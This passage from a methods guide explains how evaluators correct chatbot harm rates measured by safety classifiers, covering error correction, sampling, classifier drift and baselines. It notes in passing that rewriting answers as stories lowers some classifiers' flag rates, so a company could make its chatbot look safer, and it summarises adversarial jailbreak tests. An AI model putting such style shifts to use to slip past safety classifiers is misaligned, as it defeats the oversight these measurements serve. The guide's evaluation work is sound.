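Once evaluators have estimates of sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the flag rate. Flags come from harmful outputs that the classifier catches and harmless outputs that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flag rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

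and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works only if the classifier does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, and it assumes that the error rates are the same on the labelled outputs as on the rest. In the running example, the flag rate is 6.8% and both error rates are 5%, so the correction gives (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.9 = 2%, which is the true rate.

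Now suppose that a study of another product gets a flag rate of 2% with a classifier whose sensitivity is 85%.

| Specificity | False positive rate | Corrected true rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 2% | 0% |

All three specificity values would look excellent in a developer's documentation, yet lowering specificity by half a percentage point cuts the corrected rate from 1.2% to 0.6%, and another half point cuts it to zero. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 70% instead of 85%, with specificity at 98.5%, the corrected rate would only rise from 0.6% to 0.7%.

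When a classifier flags 2% of answers, the corrected rate is negative if specificity is below 98%. With the error rates that Meta publishes for Llama Guard 3 on English responses (a sensitivity of 93.1% and a false positive rate of 4.0%), the corrected rate is −2.2%, an impossible share of harmful answers. If the sample is large, the classifier probably makes fewer false flags on this product than on Meta's test set, in which case Meta's figures can't be used to correct this study's flag rate. Rounding the result up to zero and publishing it, as some evaluators would, makes the zero look like a finding.

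False positives make up a larger share of detections when the harm is rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating posts, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of the detections false. Pinterest normally reports its measured rate uncorrected, and corrects it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of that rate. At a flag rate of 2%, that threshold is a false positive rate of 0.2%, so an outside study using a publicly available classifier will nearly always need the correction.

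When flags are common, the correction may hardly change the rate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. In a labelled set, the classifier caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and cleared 129 of 137 harmless ones. The flag rate of 26.1% became 26.5% after correction, because the misses and the false flags almost cancelled out. If the same classifier had flagged 6% of skills, the corrected rate would have been about 0.3%.

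The correction was larger in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police logs. The language models flagged evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents. After an adjustment based on human review, the estimate fell to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

Another option is to apply the correction only where harmful cases are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy, which occur in about one report in a thousand. When cases are that rare, nearly any false positive rate would produce more false cases than true ones. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports flagged by an initial screening, of which human reviewers judged about 78% to be true cases. The corrected number covers only those reports, so any cases the screening missed need a separate check.

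### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Specificity is also an estimate. If the evaluators in the 2% example measured it by labelling 400 harmless outputs, and the classifier wrongly flagged 6 of them, the estimated false positive rate is 1.5% and the corrected true rate is 0.6%. But the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%. At the low end, the corrected true rate is about 1.7%. At any false positive rate of 2% or more, false positives could account for every flag in the study. The true rate could therefore be zero, so the evaluators can't claim on this evidence that the product produces harmful outputs at all.

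Lowering the upper end of the interval to 2% would require roughly 3,000 harmless outputs with the same share of false flags. Few campaign groups or newsrooms could afford that much labelling.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the combined uncertainty. They derive it for the share of "correct" answers, but it works the same way for harmful ones. Write *f* for the flag rate among *n* outputs, π for the corrected true rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs that people labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

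[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples. The term for sensitivity is multiplied by π², which is tiny when harm is rare. In the 2% example, with 10,000 outputs and labels for 400 harmless and 100 harmful ones, about 95% of the variance comes from the 400 harmless outputs, so labelling more harmful outputs would barely narrow the interval. A weak classifier makes the divisor small, which widens the whole interval.

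Lee and colleagues tested their method in simulations with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and 200 human labels. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as intended, 95% of the time. They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Across six chatbots, the corrected intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

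*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how often 17 language models give authoritarian answers. It used the same correction, under the name "adjusted count", and recalculated it many times on resampled data (bootstrapping) so that the intervals would include the uncertainty in the error rates. On one set of open-ended questions, the corrected rate for EuroLLM 9B was 52.1%, with an interval from 33% to 100%, so the interval put no upper limit on the rate.

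Kim and colleagues used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. They used a language model as the classifier and checked it against 164 human-labelled pairs. The corrected overlap was 20.9% for pairs of AI reviewers (interval 16.2% to 25.4%) and 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer (0.3% to 9.0%). Although both estimates used the same classifier and labels, the lower rate is almost indistinguishable from zero.

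Instead of using human labels to correct a classifier, evaluators could label a random sample of outputs and report the share that is harmful. Lee and colleagues work out which approach has lower variance for the same number of labels. They assume, generously to the classifier, that it can process an unlimited number of outputs. Under their condition, if sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, human labels alone have lower variance when the true rate is below about 6%. If both are 99%, the threshold is about 1%. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven classifiers they tried was good enough to beat human labels alone at any true rate.

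### Reviewing every flag and a sample of the rest

The classifier is more useful for deciding which outputs people should read. People then label every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The estimated rate of harmful outputs is the sum of the number found among the flagged outputs and the number projected from the sample to all unflagged outputs, divided by the total number of outputs.

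If the true rate in the 2% example is 0.6%, 60 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful. The classifier flags 200 outputs, including 51 of the harmful ones, and misses the other 9. The labellers read all 200 flagged outputs and find the 51. They also read 600 of the 9,800 unflagged outputs and quite likely find no harmful ones, since there are only 9. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of the unflagged outputs, or 49, may then still be harmful. The true rate in this collection therefore lies between 0.51% and about 1.0%. The Rogan–Gladen correction with 400 harmless labels gave a range of 0% to 1.7%, before counting any other uncertainty.

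The lower limit is much firmer because people have read the 51 harmful outputs, so nobody has to estimate how many flags were false. The design also doesn't depend on error rates measured elsewhere.

Its weak point is the unflagged sample, where each label stands for many outputs. In the example, each of the 600 labels stands for about 16. If labellers wrongly call 1% of harmless outputs harmful, they will mislabel about six, which the calculation scales up to 98, more than the 60 real harmful outputs. In Farahat's audit, which also uses readings of both flagged and unflagged records, a single reading could stand for 300 records. It makes sense for a second person, also blind, to recheck every output in the unflagged sample labelled harmful.

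Pinterest uses a more flexible version. It favours posts that have many views or that its existing safety models score as risky, but every post has some chance of selection, including those with no score. It then weights each post by one divided by its selection probability, so the extra risky posts don't inflate the result. An outside group could do the same with a classifier's scores, but it must not exclude the low-scoring outputs, since that would bring verification bias back.

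### Prediction-powered inference

A related method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), subtracts the classifier's average error from the flag rate. Evaluators label a random sample of outputs, compare the classifier's flag rate in the sample with the share that people call harmful, and subtract the difference from the overall flag rate. Suppose they label 800 of the 10,000 outputs, and the classifier flags 16 of these while people call 5 harmful. The classifier overcounts by 11 in 800, or about 1.4 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.0% − 1.4% = 0.6%.

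A tuned version, PPI++, gives the classifier more weight the more accurate it is. If the classifier is nearly useless, the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with Rogan–Gladen. They prove that PPI is unbiased for any number of labels and that, when the labels are a random sample, its large-sample variance is never higher than Rogan–Gladen's. In their simulations with about 20 human labels, Rogan–Gladen was considerably biased. They also tested the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes, using a tenth of the votes as human labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for plain PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which at the upper end is too wide to be useful.

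These widths are much larger than the 18 to 27 points that Lee and colleagues got for Rogan–Gladen on data from the same website, probably because Chen and colleagues had only 41 to 49 labels for each comparison and their classifiers were poor, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46. Their simulations covered only true rates from 10% to 90%, and sensitivities and specificities from 60% to 80%, so they didn't test rare harms with a specificity close to 99%.

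The variance formulas allow a rough comparison for that case. The margins here are for the 2% example, with 10,000 outputs, a true rate of 0.6% and 800 human labels.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen, 800 random labels | ±1.1 |
| Plain PPI, 800 random labels | ±0.9 |
| Human labels alone, 800 at random | ±0.5 |
| PPI++, 800 random labels | ±0.5 |
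| All 200 flags and 600 of the rest | ±0.3 |

The margins are rough, because 800 random outputs would include only about five harmful ones, but the ranking of the methods is still informative. Plain PPI does worse than human labels alone, because the false flags outnumber the harmful outputs and add more noise than information. PPI++ does only slightly better than human labels alone. The choice of which outputs to label affects the margin more than the choice of formula.

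Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen to PPI, because PPI fails if the labelled set has a different share of harmful outputs from the study. If the 800 labelled outputs came from a test set that was half harmful, the classifier would flag 346 of them and people would call 400 harmful. The classifier's count would be too low by 54, or 6.75 percentage points. PPI would add this to the study's flag rate and estimate the true rate as 8.75% instead of 0.6%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.6%, as long as sensitivity and specificity were the same in both sets.

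The two papers assume different ways of collecting labels, so they don't really contradict each other. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the study's own outputs has no reason to use Rogan–Gladen, which gives wider intervals than PPI. If the only labels available come from an existing set with a far higher share of harmful examples than the product's outputs, the evaluator can't use PPI and has to assume that the classifier's error rates on that set also hold for the study's outputs.

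### When the flag rate is zero

A company may report that an automated check flagged none of its chatbot's conversations even when those conversations contain defects. Zhang and colleagues found this with their own ordering chatbot. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the automated gate that decides whether a conversation passes flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate from a flag rate of zero. The numerator becomes specificity minus 1, which is zero or negative, so the corrected rate is never above zero. The gate's sensitivity in this batch was 0 out of 23, and by the rule of three, its upper bound is about 13%. Sensitivity may therefore be zero, in which case zero flags are compatible with any true rate.

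Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a classifier flags nothing, the result can't bound the true rate without independent human data. They are right, but with such data, zero flags can be quite informative. If evaluators had shown that a classifier's sensitivity was 85%, zero flags among 1,000 outputs would limit the flag rate to about 0.3% and the true rate to about 0.35%. If its sensitivity were 10%, the limit on the true rate would rise to about 3%.

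The gate flagged nothing in this case because nobody had connected it to the quality scores that the company's language model gave each conversation. It reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate still passed all 220. The study covered a single product, used test conversations rather than real customers, and relied on one analyst to confirm the defects in a batch, so its numbers may not apply elsewhere. But an outsider who saw only the 0% could not have known whether the chatbot was good or the gate simply didn't check quality.

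## Whether a classifier's accuracy carries over

Evaluators may take a classifier's sensitivity and specificity from its developer's documentation because labelling hundreds of a product's outputs is expensive. Those figures are usable only if the classifier errs as often on the product's outputs as it did on the developer's test set. Its error rates may differ because of distribution shift, a difference between the material used to validate a classifier and the material a study applies it to.

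Error rates can change even if the classifier treats each kind of output as before. A published sensitivity is an average over the kinds of harmful output in the test set. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful answers written as plain instructions and 60% of those written as fiction. On a test set with nine plain answers for every fictional one, its sensitivity is 91.5%. On a storytelling app where 70% of the harmful answers are fiction, it is 70.5%. An evaluator could recalculate the average for any mix from the two separate figures, but not from the published average alone. The published average also doesn't show how well the classifier handles material missing from the test set, such as slang coined after its training ended.

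### The same answer in a different style

Eiras and colleagues tested whether style alone affects a classifier. They had a language model rewrite their 100 examples as bulleted lists, news reports and stories while keeping the content. A human annotator labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and matched them on at least 99% of the examples in each style. The rewriting therefore hardly changed how harmful the responses seemed to a human reader, but it changed some of the classifiers' error rates a lot.

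| Classifier | Harmful responses missed: original | Harmful responses missed: story | Harmless responses flagged: original | Harmless responses flagged: story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

(The paper's text puts WildGuard's rise in misses at 12 points, but its table gives 10.)

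Each percentage covers only 50 responses. With stories, the classifier from HarmBench, a public safety test, missed 18 responses instead of 6. This 24-point rise is hard to attribute to luck because the content of the 50 responses was the same. Llama Guard 3 made one fewer miss and three more false flags, too few to tell whether stories affect it. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 24% but made little difference to the other classifiers. Lists made little difference to any of them.

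Three of the four classifiers flagged fewer answers, both harmful and harmless, when the answers were rewritten as stories. If 2% of a product's answers were harmful, HarmBench's classifier would flag about 23% of all answers in their original style and about 15% if they were written as stories. A company could therefore make its chatbot appear safer by having it answer in a more story-like style.

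Even the original error rates may be underestimates. The examples came from a public comparison set that is older than three of the four classifiers, and Eiras and colleagues suspect that some developers trained on it or similar data. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool with code published by the research organisation RAND, also found in preliminary experiments on four benchmarks that stylistic changes in formatting, wording and length could cause errors, and that none of the four classifiers was reliable throughout.

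A classifier's accuracy also depends on the kind of prompt. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), classifiers flagged 352 of 1,435 responses to harmless prompts as harmful, about 7.8 times as many as people did.

### Language, dialect and topic

Meta reports a sensitivity of 69% for Llama Guard 4 in English. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested classifiers on about 35,000 responses in Chinese, where Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of the harmful ones and NeMo Guard caught 26%. Language probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The benchmark's builders had also transformed the questions, and that change alone increased disagreement between classifiers and reference labels in 45 of 49 combinations of classifier and topic. A model helped produce the reference labels, and three experts checked samples of them.

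NeMo Guard was 80.7% accurate on the same responses. But the published error rates imply that about 20% of those responses were harmful, so a program that never flags anything would have been about 80% accurate. The errors were also uneven across topics. Apart from a catch-all category, disagreement was greatest for sexual and vulgar content.

Perspective API has the longest record of such problems. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. The review collects findings that Perspective flagged African-American English disproportionately and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so a study that sent it long chatbot replies would have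 measured only their opening paragraphs. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's developer published an unusual amount about it, so its long list of known faults doesn't show that it is worse than services that nobody can inspect.

A classifier's low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a minority of outputs. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are in a dialect, and a classifier wrongly flags 6% of harmless answers in the dialect and 1% of other harmless answers. Its overall false positive rate is 1.5%. Even if the chatbot never produced anything harmful, researchers who relied on the classifier would find that answers in the dialect were harmful six times as often as other answers.

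### A study's own definition of harm

A classifier that does well under the usual definition of harm may do worse under the definition used in a study's headline. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 classifiers different written definitions and checked whether their verdicts changed accordingly. One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a listed topic unsafe, even a request for neutral information. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions required changing more than 15% of the verdicts, but the classifiers changed 5% on average.

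The classifiers were also about as accurate with no definition in the prompt as with the standard one. High agreement with human labels may be weak evidence that a classifier follows its instructions, because it would have given most of the same verdicts without the definition.

Alloula and colleagues then kept the same rules but removed all mention of safety, asking for class "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". The classifiers followed the altered definitions more than twice as well, so their earlier errors were not simply a failure to understand those definitions. Most of these tests used people's requests rather than a system's answers, but the paper reports a similar pattern for answers.

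When an evaluator uses an unusual definition, the labelled set should include cases that would be labelled differently under the usual one. For instance, if the study doesn't count adult content that the company permits, the set needs plenty of permitted adult content. Otherwise, a classifier that applies the usual definition could still score well.

New vocabulary is easier to deal with. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts that depend on slang or events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms in the classifier's prompt raised F1 by 0.06 on average, although at least one model did slightly worse.

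### Is a classifier no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) gives the harshest assessment. It concludes that classifiers do only slightly better than chance on average in adversarial tests, where someone is trying to get harmful output.

Schwinn and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used five methods, the simplest being to ask directly. A classifier called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people labelled the ones it flagged on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers then compared these labels with the results from four other classifiers.

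HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold didn't help much. For another classifier, JailJudge, the paper reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing). On Llama's outputs, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the method.

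*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives inconsistent figures in two places. The abstract gives 6,642 human labels, but the list of contributions gives 6,442. The first is right, since the researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid for another 4,272 to be labelled. The average accuracy across all 100 requests is 57% in the text but 53% in a caption.

A more important error is that the paper swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless outputs. It labels 1,437 harmful outputs "78%" and 5,205 harmless ones "22%", but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts can't be what was swapped, because the paper also says that outputs become scarcer at each level from 1 to 5, so the top three levels, which count as harmful, can hold at most 60% of them. By the human labels, then, nearly four fifths of StrongREJECT's flags were false. That share depends on how many outputs came from each method and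 model, but it is a serious warning to anyone who publishes raw flag counts from adversarial tests.

The coin-flip result applies to a narrow set of outputs. People labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excluded nearly all the easy cases, such as plain refusals. Suppose a classifier gets 9,000 plain refusals right and 55% of 1,000 difficult outputs right. Its accuracy is 95.5% overall and 55% on the difficult outputs, and Schwinn and colleagues measured something close to the second figure. Their main comparison also used a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful. The result therefore can't be read as the accuracy of these classifiers on ordinary traffic, though neither step is a mistake.

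Schwinn and colleagues also left commercial systems out of the test, because companies change them without notice and often suspend accounts that submit harmful queries. The test therefore included none of the filters around a commercial product, which would change the mix of outputs that reach a classifier.

Some of the classifiers' errors may also come from differences in definition. The labellers judged whether the model complied, regardless of whether the instructions it gave would work. A classifier that looks for content in particular hazard categories could reasonably disagree with them.

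Still, most flags come from difficult outputs. On a set that is half harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so an accuracy near 50% means the two add up to about 1, where the correction formula stops working. An evaluator who flagged the outputs of an adversarial test with one classifier and checked the flags with one of these four would learn very little from the check.

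### When classifiers agree

Two classifiers can agree on most outputs and still disagree about which ones are harmful. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used Llama Guard to evaluate its method for making models safer. As a check, a second classifier built on a DeepSeek model labelled the same 400 responses.

| | Second classifier: unsafe | Second classifier: safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
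| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

The two classifiers agree on 361 of the 400 responses, or 90%, and kappa is about 0.59. But the second classifier labels 26 of Llama Guard's 62 flagged responses safe, and both flag only 36 of the 75 responses that at least one of them flags. The table can't show which classifier is right about the 39 disputed responses, or whether they are right about the other 361.

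Schwinn and colleagues used human labels to check whether agreement among four classifiers predicts correctness. For each output, they calculated a score that is 1 when all four classifiers give the same verdict and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1, but the classifiers consistently contradicted the human labels.

On outputs that all the other classifiers got wrong, one classifier's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and another's from 59% to 30%. If the classifiers made mistakes independently, their accuracy on these outputs should have been about the same as on any others. They evidently share many of their mistakes, so a majority vote among them would repeat those mistakes.

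Part of this pattern may come from the human labels, because one wrong label makes every classifier look wrong. In a spot check of 90 labels, the authors agreed with 95%. If 5% of the labels in the balanced subset were wrong, about 140 outputs would be affected. But at most one classifier was right on 971 outputs, so labelling errors probably explain only a small part of the pattern.

### Classifiers that change during a study

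A hosted classifier can change during a study even when the material stays the same. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) sent Perspective API the same text of roughly 100,000 prompts it had first scored before September 2020. The number it rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%.

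Some changes happened much faster. One method for making language models less toxic had a published toxicity figure of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later, the figure was 23.6%, and they found no announcement that would explain the drop.

Perspective API stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026, and its developer offers no direct help with moving to another tool, according to the shutdown notice. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and later researchers can use these scores as a fixed reference. They also criticise OpenAI's moderation service because its model name, "omni-moderation-latest", doesn't identify a fixed version.

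General language models used as classifiers also change between versions, and not in a consistent direction. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, a kappa-type measure of agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. Because the models ran on a hosted platform, the models or the software serving them could have caused these changes.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, removed that ambiguity by using downloadable models with fixed weights. When scoring research proposals, the newer Qwen model was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a separate and specific justification for each. On a set of code reviews, the same Mistral model could still tell good from bad. Neither study concerned safety,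 so the sizes of these shifts may not apply to safety classifiers, but there is little reason to expect a safety classifier's threshold to work the same way after an update.

### Checking the classifier within the study

Labelling a random sample of the study's own outputs also guards against distribution shift, because the sample has the study's mix of languages, styles and topics. But claims about a subgroup need labels from that subgroup. By the rule of three, showing that the false positive rate is below 1% in each of five languages takes about 1,500 harmless outputs with no false flags, and measuring sensitivity takes more. A group that can't label that many outputs can still publish the overall rate and leave per-language rates out of the headline. A claim about change over time needs labels from both dates, because the product's style may have changed in a way that affects how the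 classifier scores it.

Evaluators should also freeze the classifier. With an open-weight model, they can keep the exact weights, prompt, settings and threshold. With a hosted service, they can ask for a dated version if there is one, classify everything within a short period, and save the raw scores with their dates. A frozen classifier can still be inaccurate. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of chatbots, six of seven open-weight models failed when used as classifiers without further training. One caught 2% of the safety failures. Another gave a readable verdict on only 22% of the items, and a poorly written script could easily have counted the rest as safe.

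To detect a change in a hosted classifier, evaluators can run it on a fixed set of human-labelled outputs at the start and end of the study. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) explains that because the outputs and their labels never change, a change in the product can't affect the result, so any shift must come from the classifier. In Li's experiments, which used ratings of answers and summaries rather than safety labels, a continuous version of this check detected an unannounced model update in all 60 runs. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, a common way of monitoring, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Two comparisons planned in advance avoid most of these false alarms.

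The fixed set has to be large if flags are rare. If none of 400 verdicts changes between the start and the end, up to about 0.75% of verdicts across all outputs may still have changed. In a study with a 2% flag rate, that could be more than a third of the flags. Evaluators can check more thoroughly by also re-running every stored output, which needs no new human labels. They should also run the classifier twice at the start, because some classifiers give slightly different verdicts each time even without an update.

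If the verdicts have changed, the remedy depends on how they changed. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating when all scores have moved by a similar amount, which for a safety classifier would mean choosing a new threshold. If the scores now rank the outputs differently, no threshold can restore the old verdicts, and the evaluators have to classify everything again with one version. If nearly all outputs get the same score, the evaluators should stop using the new version. Zhang and Yang could tell these cases apart with about 200 test calls, but evaluators studying rare harms would need a fixed set with enough harmful outputs.

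A second classifier is useful for choosing which responses people should read. In the example with Llama Guard and 400 responses, labellers would start with the 39 on which the classifiers disagree, then read the 36 that both flagged. They would also read a random sample of the 325 that both classified as safe, because the classifiers may have missed the same harmful responses.

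## Baselines and test conditions

Suppose evaluators have labelled enough outputs to know that 2% of a chatbot's answers to their prompts are harmful. They need a baseline, a second measurement made in the same way, to tell whether 2% is unusually high, whether the company's filter helps, or whether users could have found the same material with a search engine. Each baseline tests a different possible explanation of the result.

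| Baseline | What the evaluators run | Rival explanation it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative control | Outputs known to be harmless | The flags are mostly mistakes |
| Positive control | Outputs known to be harmful | The procedure misses harm, so few flags mean little |
| Another system | The same prompts on a different product | Any product would have answered this way |
| Earlier version | The same prompts on an older release | The product has always behaved like this |
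| Safeguard switched off | The same prompts on the same model without the safeguard | The model would have behaved just as well without it |
| Web search | The same questions in a search engine | The user could easily have found the material anyway |
| Harmless look-alikes | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | The product only looks safe because it refuses everything |

### Negative and positive controls

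If a classifier flags 4.5% of answers in a study and 4% (20 of 500) in the negative control, false flags could explain nearly the whole result.

Running a negative control overlaps with measuring specificity, but it tests the whole procedure, including the scripts that collect the outputs and send them to the classifier. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a team whose classifier flagged responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text. The team noticed these responses and filtered them out. A control with some blank and broken answers would have exposed the problem before the main run.

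The control set has to resemble the study's harmless outputs. In a study of violence, many of those are refusals, crime fiction, history and safety advice. If the control set consists of recipes and weather forecasts, the classifier will probably flag none of it, and the evaluators will underestimate its false positive rate.

For a positive control, evaluators mix known harmful outputs into the system's real ones and check how many of the known ones the procedure flags. This quickly exposes gross failures, such as a moderation service that returns a score of 0 for images in categories it never checked. Evaluators can't use this control for some harms, such as child sexual abuse, where possessing the images is a crime in Britain and the United States.

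The prompts also need a positive control. If a product gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts, its safeguards may be good or the prompts may be too weak to elicit harmful answers. Evaluators can check by sending the same prompts to a model with little or no safety training. If that model gives 200 harmful answers, the product's result is evidence that its safeguards work. If it also gives none, the test was too easy to reveal much about the product.

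### False rankings between systems

Giving two products the same prompts lets evaluators rule out the explanation that any chatbot would have answered the same way, but they can't assume that the classifier makes the same mistakes on both. For example, it might wrongly flag more answers from system B than from system A, perhaps because B writes long safety warnings that repeat the dangerous words. B would then appear less safe even if both systems had the same true rate of unsafe answers and the classifier caught the same share of them.

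| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 2% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 4% |
| Harmful answers flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 49 | 196 |
| Flag rate | 2.8% | 5.7% |

System B appears twice as dangerous as system A, although they are equally safe. The gap between their flag rates is more than seven standard errors wide, so a significance test would give overwhelming evidence of a difference, but that difference is in the classifier's errors. If A's true rate were 4%, its flag rate would be 4.6%, and A would still look safer than B despite producing twice as much harm.

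A classifier can be equally accurate on two systems that produce harmful responses at the same rate, yet flag one system more often than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each system's responses are harmful and the classifier is 80% accurate on both, but the expected flag rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

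Changing the classifier can reverse a ranking. The same paper cites an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based classifier. When ChatGPT judged the answers, the figures were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The paper also cites evidence that language models used as classifiers favour their own outputs, so a company's model is a poor choice for comparing its chatbot with a rival's.

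The remedy that takes the least work is to have people read every flagged answer from both systems. In the example, they would read 425 answers and find 90 harmful ones from each system. They would also need to read a random sample of each system's unflagged answers, because the classifier may miss more harmful answers on one system than on the other.

Comparing a product with an earlier version raises the same problem, and the earlier version may no longer be available. Developer interfaces often keep dated versions for a while, but consumer apps usually replace the old model immediately. Evaluators who want to claim later that a product has changed have to save its full outputs now, so that they can run the same classifier on the old and new outputs together.

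### What a safeguard or a search engine changes

The best evidence that a filter works comes from running the same prompts with and without it. Suppose a model gives 30 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts with its output filter off and 6 with it on. The filter stopped 80% of them. Another company's model gives 7 without its filter and 6 with it, so that filter stopped only one. An outsider who can only test the finished products would measure the same rate of harmful answers, 0.6%, for both.

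Without special access, outsiders can make this comparison only with open-weight models and with developer interfaces that let customers adjust the filters. Whoever runs the comparison should also count the harmless answers that the filters block.

Web search is a useful baseline when the claim is that a chatbot gives people dangerous abilities. A fair comparison gives two groups the same task and the same amount of time, one with the chatbot and one with a search engine. Experts then rate each group's work without knowing which tool it used. If the results are equally good, the chatbot's help may still have been reckless, but it didn't add much to what people could do with a search engine.

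A search-engine baseline is of little use when the harm lies in the writing itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. A search engine might find suicide notes by other people, but it wouldn't compose one for that child. PBS, covering an earlier test of ChatGPT, also reported that chatbots affect teenagers differently than search engines do because of how chatbots are designed.

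### Harmless requests that look dangerous

A product that refuses everything gets the best score on a test containing only dangerous requests. Evaluators can prevent this by adding harmless requests with similar vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process or which household chemicals are unsafe to mix.

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product A | 95% | 4% |
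| Product B | 98% | 55% |
| A program that always refuses | 100% | 100% |

On dangerous requests alone, product B scores better than product A, and the useless program scores better than both. When the second column is also considered, most people would call A the better product, though a company that makes chatbots for small children might reasonably prefer B.

The most informative look-alike prompts come in pairs that differ in a single respect. For example, a question about where to buy a hunting knife is ordinary by itself but alarming after a message about revenge. A chatbot that refuses both versions equally often is reacting to the word "knife", while one that refuses only the second is using the context.

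### Which product was tested

A consumer app has its own system prompt and filters, so it can answer a prompt differently from the same model on the developer interface. Evaluators prefer the developer interface because a script can send thousands of prompts through it. If their headline claim is about the app, they should also run at least a random subset of the prompts through the app and compare the results.

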